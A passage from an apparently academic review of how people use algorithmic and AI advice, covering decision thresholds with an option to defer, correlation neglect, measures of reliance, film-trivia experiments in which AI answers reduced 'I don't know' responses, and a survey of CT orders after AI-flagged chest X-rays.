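McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a recommendation as changing both the decision-maker's belief and their decision threshold. In one example, a judge decides whether to jail or release a defendant. A judge who releases a defendant against the algorithm's recommendation suffers an extra loss, such as public criticism, if the defendant then commits a crime. The judge therefore accepts less risk when releasing defendants the algorithm recommends jailing. As a result, the judge follows the recommendation more often and ignores some of what they learned in court.

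The extra loss falls on the judge and not on the public, so the judge's best choice is no longer the same as the public's. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can then lead to worse decisions than no recommendation. Without the extra loss, a recommendation that the judge interprets correctly cannot make decisions worse.

Their model has two actions, but in the three-way example the doctor can also avoid blame by deferring, so adding the same kind of extra loss gives a different result. Suppose that sending home a flagged patient who turns out to be sick feels like a loss of 200 instead of 100. Then β falls from 5% to 5/(5 + 195), or 2.5%, while α stays at 75%. The doctor scans some patients who should go home but treats no more patients than before. Now suppose that needless treatment feels like a loss of 40 instead of 20 when the software left the film unmarked. For those patients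 α rises to 35/(35 + 5), or 87.5%, and the doctor again orders more scans.

This holds for a perfect scan. If the scan misses one sick patient in ten, and the doctor would also be blamed for a miss after a clear scan, a flag lowers both thresholds, one from 7.6% to 3.8% and the other from 46.4% to 34.2%. So the doctor treats some flagged patients without the scan they should have had.

Advice can also provide cover. If the software also left the film unmarked, the doctor can point to that, so a missed disease may feel like a loss of 50 instead of 100. This raises β from 5% to 10%, so the doctor sends home some patients who need a scan. In a choice between two actions, blame for overriding and cover for following both push people towards the advice, so they are hard to tell apart. With a perfect scan available, blame increases deferral and cover reduces it, so an experiment with a third option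 could show which one is affecting decisions.

The evidence that thresholds move comes from choices between two options. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. Judges could already see an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation not to demand money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk, without changing how the algorithm calculated risk. Lenient decisions for these defendants rose by 50% compared with defendants at high risk.

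The new policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which Albright estimates they had previously used in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30–40% rise in lenient decisions to the recommendation itself, for defendants near the boundary with high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. The risk prediction gave judges almost no new information about this group, so a change in their beliefs is unlikely to explain the rise. Albright's explanation is that if a release goes wrong, some of the blame falls on whoever designed the recommendation. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it, since the recommendation may also have shown judges which decisions the state preferred.

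Professional tennis offers an even clearer separation, because officials received no advice before deciding. From 2006, players could challenge a call, and Hawk-Eye, a camera system, could overturn it in front of the crowd. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared calls with and without this review. With review, the rate of mistaken "in" calls was 8.6 percentage points higher for balls that landed up to 20 mm out, and the rate of mistaken "out" calls was 4.1 points lower for balls that landed up to 20 mm in.

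Officials had good reason to avoid mistaken "out" calls, which stop play. If such a call is overturned, the umpire has to decide whether to replay the point, and that can start another argument. Tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random, but officials also adjusted within matches. After a call was overturned, they shifted their close calls away from that kind of mistake. Since Hawk-Eye gave them no information about a ball before they called it, the change must have come from how they felt about each error or how carefully they watched.

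Baseball provides weaker evidence of the same kind. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, found that umpires moved their boundary between balls and strikes towards the automated one after Major League Baseball introduced a challenge system. The consistency of their calls mostly followed its earlier trend. Umpires seem to have changed their threshold without judging pitches any better, but the league redefined the strike zone at the same time.

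### Correlation neglect

Multiplying the odds by 9 is correct only if the software's mistakes are unrelated to the doctor's. They are often related, because the software and the doctor read the same film. A fold of skin that resembles the edge of a collapsed lung may mislead them both. Someone who treats the AI's advice as independent evidence in such cases counts the shared evidence twice, a mistake known as correlation neglect.

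Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give an example that shows why it matters whether the doctor's and the AI's judgments are independent. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones, so either flag has a likelihood ratio of 70. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If the threshold is 5% for a scan and 75% for treatment, the doctor should order a scan after one flag and treat after two independent flags.

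Now suppose the same features mislead both the doctor and the AI. Among patients whom the doctor has already flagged, the AI flags 90% of the sick and half of the healthy. Its flag has a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and raises the doctor's belief that the patient is sick from 6.5% to 11%. The doctor should still order the scan. A doctor who ignored the correlation would put the probability at 83% and treat immediately. When the AI agrees with a person, correlation neglect makes the person too certain, and so likely to defer too little.

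Amin and colleagues' general model has a person estimate an unknown quantity from a set of clues, with help from an AI that has its own set. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The model measures the quality of information by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. With squared error as the loss, a person who neglects the overlap has an expected loss of

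1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

Here τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knows at the start, τ_H is the precision of the person's clues, and τ_A is the precision of the AI's clues. The first term is the loss if no clues overlapped, and the second is the penalty for overlap.

If λ is below one half, the AI always improves the person's estimates, despite the double counting. Above one half, it improves them only if τ_A is greater than (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τ_H). For example, if τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and λ is 0.67, an AI with a precision below 0.68 makes the person's estimates worse. Between 0.68 and about 1.10, the person with the AI does better than either alone. Above that, the AI alone does better than the person with the AI. A person who allowed for the overlap correctly would never be worse off with the AI.

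Better AI does not necessarily reduce the overlap. If each new version draws more clues at random from the same pool, the share the person already has stays about the same. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI to predict what people miss, or designing displays that separate new information from what the person already knows. They present a theory and no new experiment, although they cite one in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances.

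The framework probably understates the harm for three-way choices, because the person in it only has to give an estimate and loses nothing extra by being too sure of it. In a three-way choice, a doctor who is too sure also skips the scan that would have revealed the mistake.

A person could avoid estimating the overlap by learning from experience how often the answer is "yes" for each combination of their own confidence and the AI's. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) show in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* that if the probability of a "yes" never falls as either confidence rises, the best rule for two actions is a cut-off on the AI's confidence, with a different cut-off for each level of the person's own. With a third action, the same condition would give two cut-offs at each level. Learning these cut-offs requires knowing the outcomes of past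 cases, including those the person rejected.

### A model of how people follow advice

Bayes' rule describes how people should combine advice with their own judgement. Wang, Lu and Yin (2022), in *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?*, looked for a model of what people actually do. In their experiment, 404 people recruited online each judged 40 loans. Participants saw seven facts about the loan and the applicant, an AI's prediction of whether the applicant would default, and the AI's calibrated confidence. They then accepted or rejected the prediction. They earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost either 5 points (190 participants) or 20 points (214 participants) for a wrong one.

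The model has a utility component, which works out how much each action seems to be worth, and a selection component, which picks one. The utility component starts with two probabilities that the AI is right, one from the AI's stated confidence and one from the person's own judgement. The version that fitted best moves both towards 50% and then multiplies their odds as if they were independent. It next distorts the combined probability p with the function

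w(p) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If k is 1, the probabilities don't change. A larger k pushes them towards 0% or 100%, and a smaller k pulls them towards 50%. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −L, following the AI seems to be worth w − L(1 − w), and overriding it seems to be worth (1 − w) − Lw.

The selection component allows for mistakes. In its best-fitting form, people usually choose the action that seems better, and they do so more reliably when the difference is bigger. They are less likely to follow the AI when they disagree with it than when they agree, especially if they are confident in their own answer.

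The best versions of the model predicted choices about as well as logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and their accuracy varied less between groups of participants. Versions that used only the AI's confidence did worse, which suggests that people take their own judgement into account. Wang and colleagues predicted these participants' own judgements, rather than recording them, using a neural network trained on 211 other people who had judged loans without an AI. The network matched the average person's answer 78% of the time, so the model describes a typical participant and cannot show how any individual combined their own judgement with the AI's advice.

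When the penalty for mistakes was higher, participants behaved as if the AI was less likely to be right, and gave more weight to whether they agreed with it. Wang and colleagues also report a k of 1.99 for the low penalty and 0.63 for the high one, and conclude that people distort probabilities in opposite directions under the two penalties. This conclusion is doubtful because the distortion multiplies the log odds by k, and moving the probabilities towards 50% also multiplies the log odds by a constant. Only the product of k and this constant affects choices, so a different k with a different constant would fit just as well.

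With only two actions, the penalty should not affect a rational participant, who follows the AI whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. The penalty would matter if participants could skip a loan for zero points. Skipping would then be best in the high-penalty group whenever neither answer was more than two-thirds likely to be correct, but it would never be best in the low-penalty group.

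The model assigns values to following and overriding the AI's advice. To include deferral, it would instead have to assign values to accepting, rejecting and deferring the case. It would also need a rule for how agreement with the AI affects deferral, and data from people who were able to defer.

*Decoding AI's Nudge* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2024), a later paper by the same group, models AI assistance as a change in how much weight people give each piece of information. The model predicted people's choices in a diabetes task better than several alternatives. It turns a probability into a "yes" or "no" using a 50% cut-off, so a version with deferral would need two cut-offs.

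### A definition of reliance

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow advice from how well they choose when to follow it. The reliance level is the proportion of cases in which the person's final decision follows the AI, counting only cases where their first judgement differed from its advice. The appropriate level is that of a rational person who sees the same information, knows how reliable each judgement is for that kind of case, and picks the better one. Over-reliance means following the AI more often than this rational person would.

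Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 X-rays. The AI is right about 45 of the 50 sharp X-rays but only 5 of the 50 blurred ones. A rational doctor follows the AI on all the sharp X-rays and none of the blurred ones, and gets 90 right. Even this doctor follows wrong advice five times, which the usual definition would count as over-reliance. Two real doctors might do as follows.

| | Sharp films on which the doctor follows the AI | Blurred films on which the doctor follows the AI | Reliance level | Correct decisions |
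|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational doctor | 50 | 0 | 50% | 90 |
| Doctor A | 40 | 10 | 50% | 74 |
| Doctor B | 50 | 20 | 70% | 74 |

Doctor A follows the AI as often as the rational doctor, but on the wrong films. Doctor B follows it too often. To separate these problems, Guo and colleagues calculate the best possible score at each doctor's reliance level, which is 90 for Doctor A and 74 for Doctor B. The reliance loss is how far this best possible score falls below the rational doctor's score, and the discrimination loss is how far the doctor's actual score falls below the best possible one. They divide both losses by the most that combining the two judgements could add, which is 40 here, because the rational doctor gets 90 right and always or never following the AI would get 50 right. Doctor A has a discrimination loss of 16/40 and no reliance loss, and Doctor B has the reverse, so telling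 both to follow the AI less would help only Doctor B.

Guo and colleagues applied this to three published experiments. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suggested that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed it too often, but found that this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational person would have gained little from combining its answers with theirs.

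In the third experiment, people gave both a probability that a defendant would be rearrested and a yes-or-no prediction. No fixed rule linked the two answers. This is a problem for any threshold model, because advice could correct someone's belief without correcting their decision.

With a third option, the framework would need two rates instead of a single reliance level, one for following the AI and one for deferring. It would have to compare each person with a rational person who had the same two rates. It would also need a score for deferring. If the penalty for deferring were a twentieth of the penalty for an error, the rational doctor would defer on all 100 films, since even the better judgement is wrong one time in ten. The appropriate reliance level would then be zero, although the AI is very accurate on sharp films.

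The definition would also have to include cases in which the person and the AI agree. It currently leaves them out because, when the two recommendations are identical, we can't infer anything about reliance from the person's choice. But a doctor and an AI can both lean towards "no disease" while being unsure, and the doctor may then be right to order a scan.

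## Suspending judgement when an AI answer is available

In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues reported five experiments that directly measured how often people withhold judgement with and without AI advice. Each of the 3,132 participants got the same six questions about films and could decline to answer any of them.

One question was which pet Asenath keeps in *Joseph: King of Dreams*, and another was which vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose such details because little text online describes them, so a language model is likely to invent an answer. The AI was StepFun's language model Step 3.5 Flash. It answered that Asenath's pet was a monkey, a falcon or a dove, but she has a cat.

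The researchers wanted the advice to be wrong. If an AI that is usually right made people say "I don't know" less often, those people might simply be relying sensibly on a good source.

However, the AI's advice was occasionally right. In every experiment except the first, participants with AI saw one of three recorded answers to each question. Marcoccia and colleagues describe all 18 recorded answers as incorrect, but their list of acceptable answers includes "green" for the turtle and "white" for the football uniform. One recorded answer described a green turtle, and another described a white uniform with dark blue trim. Someone who copied the AI every time could therefore have got about 11% of the questions right.

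### The five experiments

In Study 1a (314 participants), one group could send each question to the AI before answering, and the other group had no AI. No money depended on the answers. Participants without AI withheld judgement on 36% of the questions, and those with AI on 6%. The AI failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b (310 participants) replaced the live model with the recorded answers. The rates in Study 1b were 44% without AI and 3% with it.

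Studies 2, 3 and 4 each divided participants into four groups, with or without AI and with or without stakes. In the groups with stakes, participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer. In Study 2 (812 participants), the researchers explained this payment rule once, at the start, and asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 after each question. Even without AI, participants withheld judgement much less often than those in Studies 1a and 1b, and the researchers suspected that the ratings had encouraged guessing. Study 3 (843 participants) dropped the ratings and repeated the payment rule with every question. Study 4 (853 participants) did the same, but displayed the AI's answer automatically instead of on request.

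| Study | Stakes | Withheld, no AI | Withheld, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | None | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | None | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | None | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | 10 cents | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | None | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 10 cents | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | None | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | 10 cents | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

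The percentages are shares of all six questions, including those that participants declined to answer. In every comparison, participants with AI withheld judgement far less often. Study 4 rules out one simple explanation, that people who ask an AI for an answer have already decided to give one. Its participants had not asked for the advice, and the drop was just as large.

Participants with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given wrong answers to questions they would have answered correctly alone. Without stakes, participants with AI got between 7% and 11% right, about what they would have scored by copying the AI every time.

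How much withholding fell when AI advice was available depends on the study, because the rate without AI ranged from 17% to 44%. Press reports have sometimes mixed figures from different studies. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* says that incentives raised the willingness to admit ignorance from 3% to 8%, but the 3% comes from Study 1b and the 8% from Study 3, where the rate without incentives was 2%.

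All five experiments used the same six questions, so the repetitions show that the result holds for new participants but don't test whether it holds for new questions. Marcoccia and colleagues expect it to hold wherever an AI readily supplies a confident answer. That is plausible, but few people remember a cartoon turtle clearly, and people may hold on to their doubts more firmly in a subject they know well.

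### What the stakes changed

The stakes made participants more wary of the AI. In Study 2 they asked for its advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions with stakes and 5.44 without, and in Study 3 on 4.53 and 5.27. They also got more questions right. In Study 4, stakes raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14% among participants with AI, but left it at 27% among those without. (One sentence in the paper reverses this result, but its figures are clear.) The participants with AI in Study 4 could not avoid seeing the advice, so they must have overridden it more often when there were stakes.

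The effect on withholding was smaller. Before collecting the data, Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that higher stakes would make people withhold judgement more often but that AI would weaken this effect, producing a negative interaction between AI and stakes. They found no significant interaction in any of the three studies (p = 0.31, 0.51 and 0.78). In Study 3, for instance, higher stakes raised withholding by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 points with it. They conclude that AI and stakes act largely independently.

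This conclusion depends on measuring the effect in percentage points. In proportional terms, stakes in Study 3 raised withholding by a little over a quarter without AI, but more than quadrupled it with AI, where the rate started at 2%. The two measures can easily disagree when the starting rate is that low. The data don't support the original prediction, but they also don't show that people respond to stakes in the same way with and without AI.

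The stakes were also small. A participant could gain or lose at most 60 cents, although this was sizeable compared with the basic payment of 30 pence. Nobody knows whether a larger sum, or a threat to their reputation, would make people withhold judgement as often as they do without AI.

### The confidence criterion

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, explain how people decide whether to volunteer an answer. A person first retrieves the best answer they can find, then judges how likely it is to be right. They give the answer if this probability reaches a threshold, called the confidence criterion, and otherwise withhold it. The threshold applies to the person's belief that an answer is right, not to a belief that a case is a "yes" case.

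The best criterion depends on the payoffs. If p is the probability that the answer is right, then under the film experiments' stakes the expected gain from answering, in cents, is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

This is positive only if p is above 50%. The result agrees with Chow's rule because, relative to a correct answer, declining loses half as much as a wrong answer. Under these stakes, nobody would gain by declining a yes-or-no question, but the film questions have many possible answers, so a person's best guess can easily have less than a 50% chance of being right.

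To see whether people use such a criterion, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students at the University of Haifa a general-knowledge test of 60 questions. The students first had to answer every question and say how likely each answer was to be right. They then retook the test, but could skip questions. Some gained one shekel for each correct answer and lost one for each wrong answer. Others gained the same but lost ten shekels for each wrong answer, which raises the best criterion to 10/11, or 91%.

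For each student, the researchers found the confidence cut-off that matched the most choices to answer or skip. These cut-offs matched 92% of all choices. The average cut-off was 61% with the equal penalty and 84% with the tenfold one, so the students responded to the payoffs, though less than they should have. Being able to skip also raised the share of given answers that were right. Among students who had to produce their own answers, that share was 47% when they could not skip, 76% when they could skip with the equal penalty, and 88% when they could skip with the tenfold one.

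### What the wrong answers cost

The rates from Study 3 show how much participants with stakes earned on average. Whatever they neither withheld nor got right was wrong.

| | Correct | Wrong | Withheld | Average payoff per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 26.9% | 32.4% | 40.7% | −$0.005 |
| With AI | 16.0% | 76.2% | 7.8% | −$0.060 |

Without AI, participants nearly broke even because 45% of the answers they gave were right. With AI, only 17% were right, and participants lost an average of 36 cents over six questions, about eleven times as much as without AI. They could have avoided a loss by declining every question.

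AI access led to about 33 fewer withheld judgements and 11 fewer correct answers per hundred questions, and so to 44 more errors. An error costs ten cents when it replaces a withheld judgement and twenty when it replaces a correct answer. The drop in withheld judgements therefore accounts for about 60% of the extra loss, which an experiment that did not let people decline to answer would have missed. The drop in correct answers accounts for the other 40%. The same calculation for Studies 2 and 4 gives a loss of about six cents per question with AI and about one cent without.

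### A lower threshold or a higher belief

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people lower their threshold for answering when they have a fluent answer in front of them. A change in belief would also explain the result. The argument for this second explanation is an inference from the published averages that Marcoccia and colleagues do not make.

Only Study 2 measured confidence. It averaged 38 without AI and 74 with AI when there were stakes, and 30 and 76 when there were none. Suppose participants in both groups answered only when they were at least 50% sure. Average confidence would then be below the threshold without AI and well above it with AI. Participants with AI would seldom decline, even though both groups had the same standard for answering.

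A lower threshold alone would have reduced people's average confidence in the answers they gave, because they would have given answers that they previously considered too doubtful. But average confidence rose. Some of the rise might come from declined questions, which participants without AI probably rated very low. This cannot explain all of it, because even if participants rated every declined question at zero, those without AI would have had an average confidence of only about 48 in the answers they gave.

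Beliefs therefore almost certainly changed, but the threshold may have fallen too. Participants rated their confidence after answering, and giving an answer may itself make people surer of it. Some participants without AI probably also answered when they were less than 50% sure. In Study 2, those with stakes but no AI answered 79% of the questions. If they had been at least 50% sure each time they answered, their average confidence across all six questions would have been at least 39.5, but it was 37.7.

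Koriat and Goldsmith produced a similar pattern without any AI. In their second experiment, 30 students answered a mixture of ordinary and deceptive questions, gaining as much for a right answer as they lost for a wrong one. One deceptive question asked for the capital of Australia, which many people confidently believe is Sydney. On the deceptive questions, students thought on average that their answers had a 32% chance of being right, but only 12% were. They required about the same confidence before giving an answer to deceptive questions (63%) as to ordinary ones (68%). Yet only 21% of the answers they chose to give were right on deceptive questions, against 75% on ordinary ones. Their caution did not help on the deceptive questions because their confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right.

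The two problems need different remedies. Reminding people what an error costs should help if their threshold is too low. If they trust the AI too much, they need to know how often it is wrong. Study 3 reminded participants of the cost with every question, and those with AI still answered 92% of the time. This fits excessive trust better than a low threshold, although the reminders may have been too weak. A better test would ask people how confident they are in the best available answer before letting them decline to answer. Researchers could then estimate the threshold with and without AI, as Koriat and Goldsmith did for their two kinds of question.

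### Whether trusting the AI was reasonable

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in withholding cannot be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because this tool was unreliable. But the participants did not know that and had some reason to expect better. When the researchers put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on Monica's vehicle but were frequently correct on the others. A person who expects an AI to be right three times out of four should follow it rather than decline to answer, because the expected gain is five cents a question.

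The experiments therefore show that an unreliable AI can do harm by discouraging people from withholding judgement. They are weaker evidence that the participants behaved unreasonably. The loss of correct answers is harder to excuse, because some participants presumably remembered the right detail but accepted the AI's version instead.

A fall in withholding can also be good. Under the same stakes, someone who always copies an AI that is right 90% of the time would gain an average of eight cents a question, and would forgo that by declining to answer. The important question is whether people withhold judgement more often when the AI is less reliable. Marcoccia and colleagues say that the effect of a mostly correct AI on withholding is untested. Other experiments have varied how often the AI is right but have not measured withholding.

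### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. In three experiments, they gave people seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer and a correct answer that takes more thought. Participants could consult ChatGPT while they worked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others.

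In Study 1, with 359 participants, people without AI solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to AI solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. They could therefore distinguish good advice from bad, but not well.

Averaged across the two kinds of puzzle, accuracy rose from 46% without AI to 51% with it. Confidence rose more, from 65% to 77%. The film participants also became more confident, but their accuracy fell sharply because their AI was nearly always wrong. In both cases, people with AI were more overconfident than people without it.

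How often people follow wrong advice is good evidence of over-reliance, but weaker evidence of minimal scrutiny. People chose when to consult the AI and may have done so mainly when they were stuck. Someone who thinks hard about a puzzle, fails to solve it and then takes the AI's answer would look the same in the data as someone who copies it immediately.

Shaw and Nave then tested whether time pressure, or payment combined with feedback, would change the pattern. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate overall, but accuracy still depended heavily on whether the AI was right. In another experiment, with 450 participants, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They overrode 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed correct advice slightly more often. Because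 they got both money and feedback, the experiment cannot show which of the two helped.

Participants in these experiments could not answer "I don't know". They would have had no financial reason to do so anyway, because a wrong answer earned no money but lost none either. The results show that people often follow a fallible AI, but not whether they would have withheld judgement without it.

### When the AI is right, and when people find out

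Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, separated the effect of feedback from that of the AI's accuracy. Participants answered 30 difficult two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI, one at a time, and could change their answer after each conversation. Depending on the group, the AI argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The fifth conversation showed how much participants still relied on the AI.

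Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to rely on a helpful AI 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Participants who got no feedback did not learn to tell the two apart. An AI that had been consistently wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that had been consistently right persuaded them 38% of the time. Reliance tended to be high at the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

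This helps explain the high confidence in the film experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues describe no feedback on individual answers, so their participants had little chance to discover that the AI was unreliable. It also suggests that feedback might partly reverse the drop in withheld answers. Jones and colleagues could not test this, because their participants had to choose one of the two answers.

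Older research on internet access found the opposite effect. Risko's *Access to the Internet influences our willingness to answer questions* describes a 2015 experiment that asked people whether they knew the answers to trivia questions, such as the capital of France. According to the University of Waterloo's *Access to the Internet makes us less willing to say we know*, people with web access were more likely to say they did not know. One suggested reason is that searching lets people confirm an answer or satisfy their curiosity.

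The difference may lie in what happens after a person says "I don't know". With a search engine, it can be the first step towards finding out. In the film experiments, participants with AI had usually already seen an answer when they decided, and declining ended the question. They had no way to order a test or ask a colleague, whereas a doctor who orders a scan expects to know more when it comes back. The questions were also open-ended, so participants chose between giving an answer and withholding one, rather than between accepting, rejecting and deferring.

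## Ordering another test after AI advice

The X-ray survey by Cırıl and colleagues recorded how often emergency physicians would order a CT before and after seeing an AI's output. The researchers expected the software to reduce CT orders, but the share of answers requesting a CT rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Much of this rise comes from the way the survey counted answers, but the software also seems to have turned many wrong rejections into CT requests.

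### The rise in CT orders

The ten X-rays with a pneumothorax included five overt cases, in which it filled more than about half of one side of the chest, and five subtle ones. A first answer of "not sure" counted as a CT order.

| X-rays | CT orders before the output | CT orders after the output | Rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle pneumothorax | 15.8% | 51.1% | 35.2 |
| Overt pneumothorax | 2.2% | 30.0% | 27.9 |
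| No pneumothorax | 7.1% | 12.8% | 5.7 |
| All 20 | 8.1% | 26.7% | 18.6 |

Physicians wrongly answered "no" to X-rays showing a subtle pneumothorax 339 times. After seeing the box, they ordered a CT in 211 of those cases (62.2%), and the scan would have corrected each mistake. They rarely missed an overt pneumothorax, but 25 of their 58 "no" answers in overt cases also became CT orders.

CT orders rose most among recent graduates (25 points), but they also rose among experienced physicians. On the subtle X-rays, the CT order rate among emergency medicine specialists rose from 12.5% to 55.1%, a bigger increase than among general practitioners or trainees. At the end of the survey, 80.5% of the physicians said AI could reduce unnecessary CTs, although their orders had risen even for patients without a pneumothorax.

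### What the survey counted

The two questions measured different things. A physician who answered "yes" to the first question might also have wanted a CT, for example to see how large the pneumothorax was, but had no way to say so. That answer counted as "no CT". Everybody then answered the second question, which was about ordering a CT, so orders could have risen even if the software had influenced nobody.

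The published totals show how much this matters. The table covers the X-rays with a pneumothorax, all of which the software flagged.

| First answer | Number of answers | CT orders after the flag | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1,705 | 541 | 32% |
| Not sure | 208 | 160 | 77% |
| No | 397 | 236 | 59% |

Of the 777 new CT orders on these X-rays, 541 (70%) came from physicians who had already diagnosed the pneumothorax. The box matched their diagnosis, so it gave them little reason for new doubt, and many had probably wanted a CT from the start. The other 236 orders, which followed a "no", are a better measure of the software's influence. They make up about 10% of all answers on these X-rays, far less than the overall rise of 31.6 points.

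Even those 236 orders depend on a question that had no suitable answer for physicians who were persuaded by the box. When Cırıl and colleagues excluded the 30.2% of answer pairs that were inconsistent, CT orders rose only from 11.5% to 16.7%. The rise was still 18.6 points for subtle cases, but it shrank to 0.3 points for patients without a pneumothorax, which could easily be chance.

These smaller figures are not necessarily more accurate. A physician who answered "no", saw the box and changed their mind may have ticked "I was going to anyway and still would", because only two answers led to a CT and this was one of them. Excluding that pair of answers would discard a real change of mind. The published percentages imply that only about 270 of the 966 new CT orders remained in this analysis. The result for patients without a pneumothorax is easier to believe, because physicians had no new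 reason to order a scan when the X-ray was unmarked.

Cırıl and colleagues put most weight on another measure, the capture rate. A pneumothorax counts as captured if the physician answered "yes" at first or ordered a CT after seeing the output. For subtle cases, the rate rose from 54.8% to 85.0%. It cannot fall, because a first "yes" still counts even if the software misses the pneumothorax and the physician then abandons a correct diagnosis.

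The starting figure is also too low. It leaves out physicians who were unsure and would have ordered a CT, even though the scan would have revealed the pneumothorax. If their CT orders count both before and after the AI output, the rate for subtle cases rises from 70.6% to 85.0%, a gain of 14 points instead of 30.

The survey also cannot show what the physicians believed after seeing the output, because the second question did not ask for a diagnosis. On a flagged X-ray, 48 physicians' answers went from "not sure" to no CT. These physicians may have accepted the case and been ready to treat the patient, or they may have rejected it. The capture rate counts all 48 as missed. If the survey had repeated the first question after the output, the researchers could have tabulated all the moves between accepting, rejecting and deferring.

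### Comparison with the two-threshold model

The model predicts that a flag will turn some rejections into deferrals, and the 236 CT orders that followed a "no" fit this prediction. How much the belief should rise depends on the software's accuracy, which cannot be estimated from the survey because it included only correct outputs.

Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, tested the same software on 920 emergency patients who had both an X-ray and a CT at the hospital that supplied the survey's X-rays. The software flagged 59 of the 65 pneumothoraces and wrongly flagged two of the other 855 patients. One emergency physician, who read the same X-rays without the software's output or any clinical information, found 33 of the 65.

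In these results, the physician saw no pneumothorax in 864 patients, but 32 of them (3.7%) had one. The software flagged 31 of those 32 and at most two of the other 832. So when the software flagged an X-ray that the physician had cleared, the chance of a pneumothorax was about 94% or higher. With the earlier example's thresholds of 5% and 75%, a doctor who knew this should go straight from rejecting the case to accepting it, without ordering a scan.

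The physicians in the survey could not have known these figures, which appeared six months later, so they had good reason to trust the box less. Their acceptance threshold may also have been above 75%, since treating a pneumothorax can mean putting a tube into the chest. The figures could also overstate the software's accuracy, because Damar and Yaman included only patients who had a CT, and doctors may have ordered some of those scans because of a flag.

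The answers of initially unsure physicians are harder to reconcile with the model. In 267 of the 372 cases where physicians first answered "not sure" (72%), they kept the CT, although every output was correct. They kept it more often after a flag (77%) than after an unmarked X-ray (65%). The model predicts the opposite if the software is as accurate on X-rays that leave doctors unsure as on other X-rays. A doctor who initially puts the chance of a pneumothorax at 50% should be more than 99% sure after a flag, and would learn little from a scan. After an unmarked X-ray, the same doctor should still put the chance at about 8%, because the software misses one pneumothorax in eleven, so a scan would be worth ordering.

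Cırıl and colleagues suggest that physicians were seeking confirmation. If so, they may have doubted the box, or the alert may have made an error seem worse. The survey didn't record what physicians believed or how bad they thought an error would be, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Why AI advice reduced withholding but increased CT orders

In the film experiments, people with AI advice withheld judgement far less often. Many had no answer to a film question until the AI supplied one. The X-ray survey seems to show the reverse, but its physicians gave a definite first answer 92% of the time, so there were few deferrals for the advice to reduce, and a box gave physicians who had answered "no" a reason to doubt their answer.

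The physicians who were unsure at first are the closest comparison with the film participants. Advice did reduce their deferrals, as they dropped the CT in 105 of their 372 answers. This is weak evidence because all 372 answers began as deferrals, so the number could only go down.

The physicians also had more reason to defer the decision, because a CT would give them an answer and neither they nor a patient bore its cost in an online survey. An experiment could test how much this matters by letting people buy a reliable hint after seeing the AI's answer. If they bought hints mainly when the AI contradicted them, this would support the explanation based on where people start.

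### When the AI is wrong

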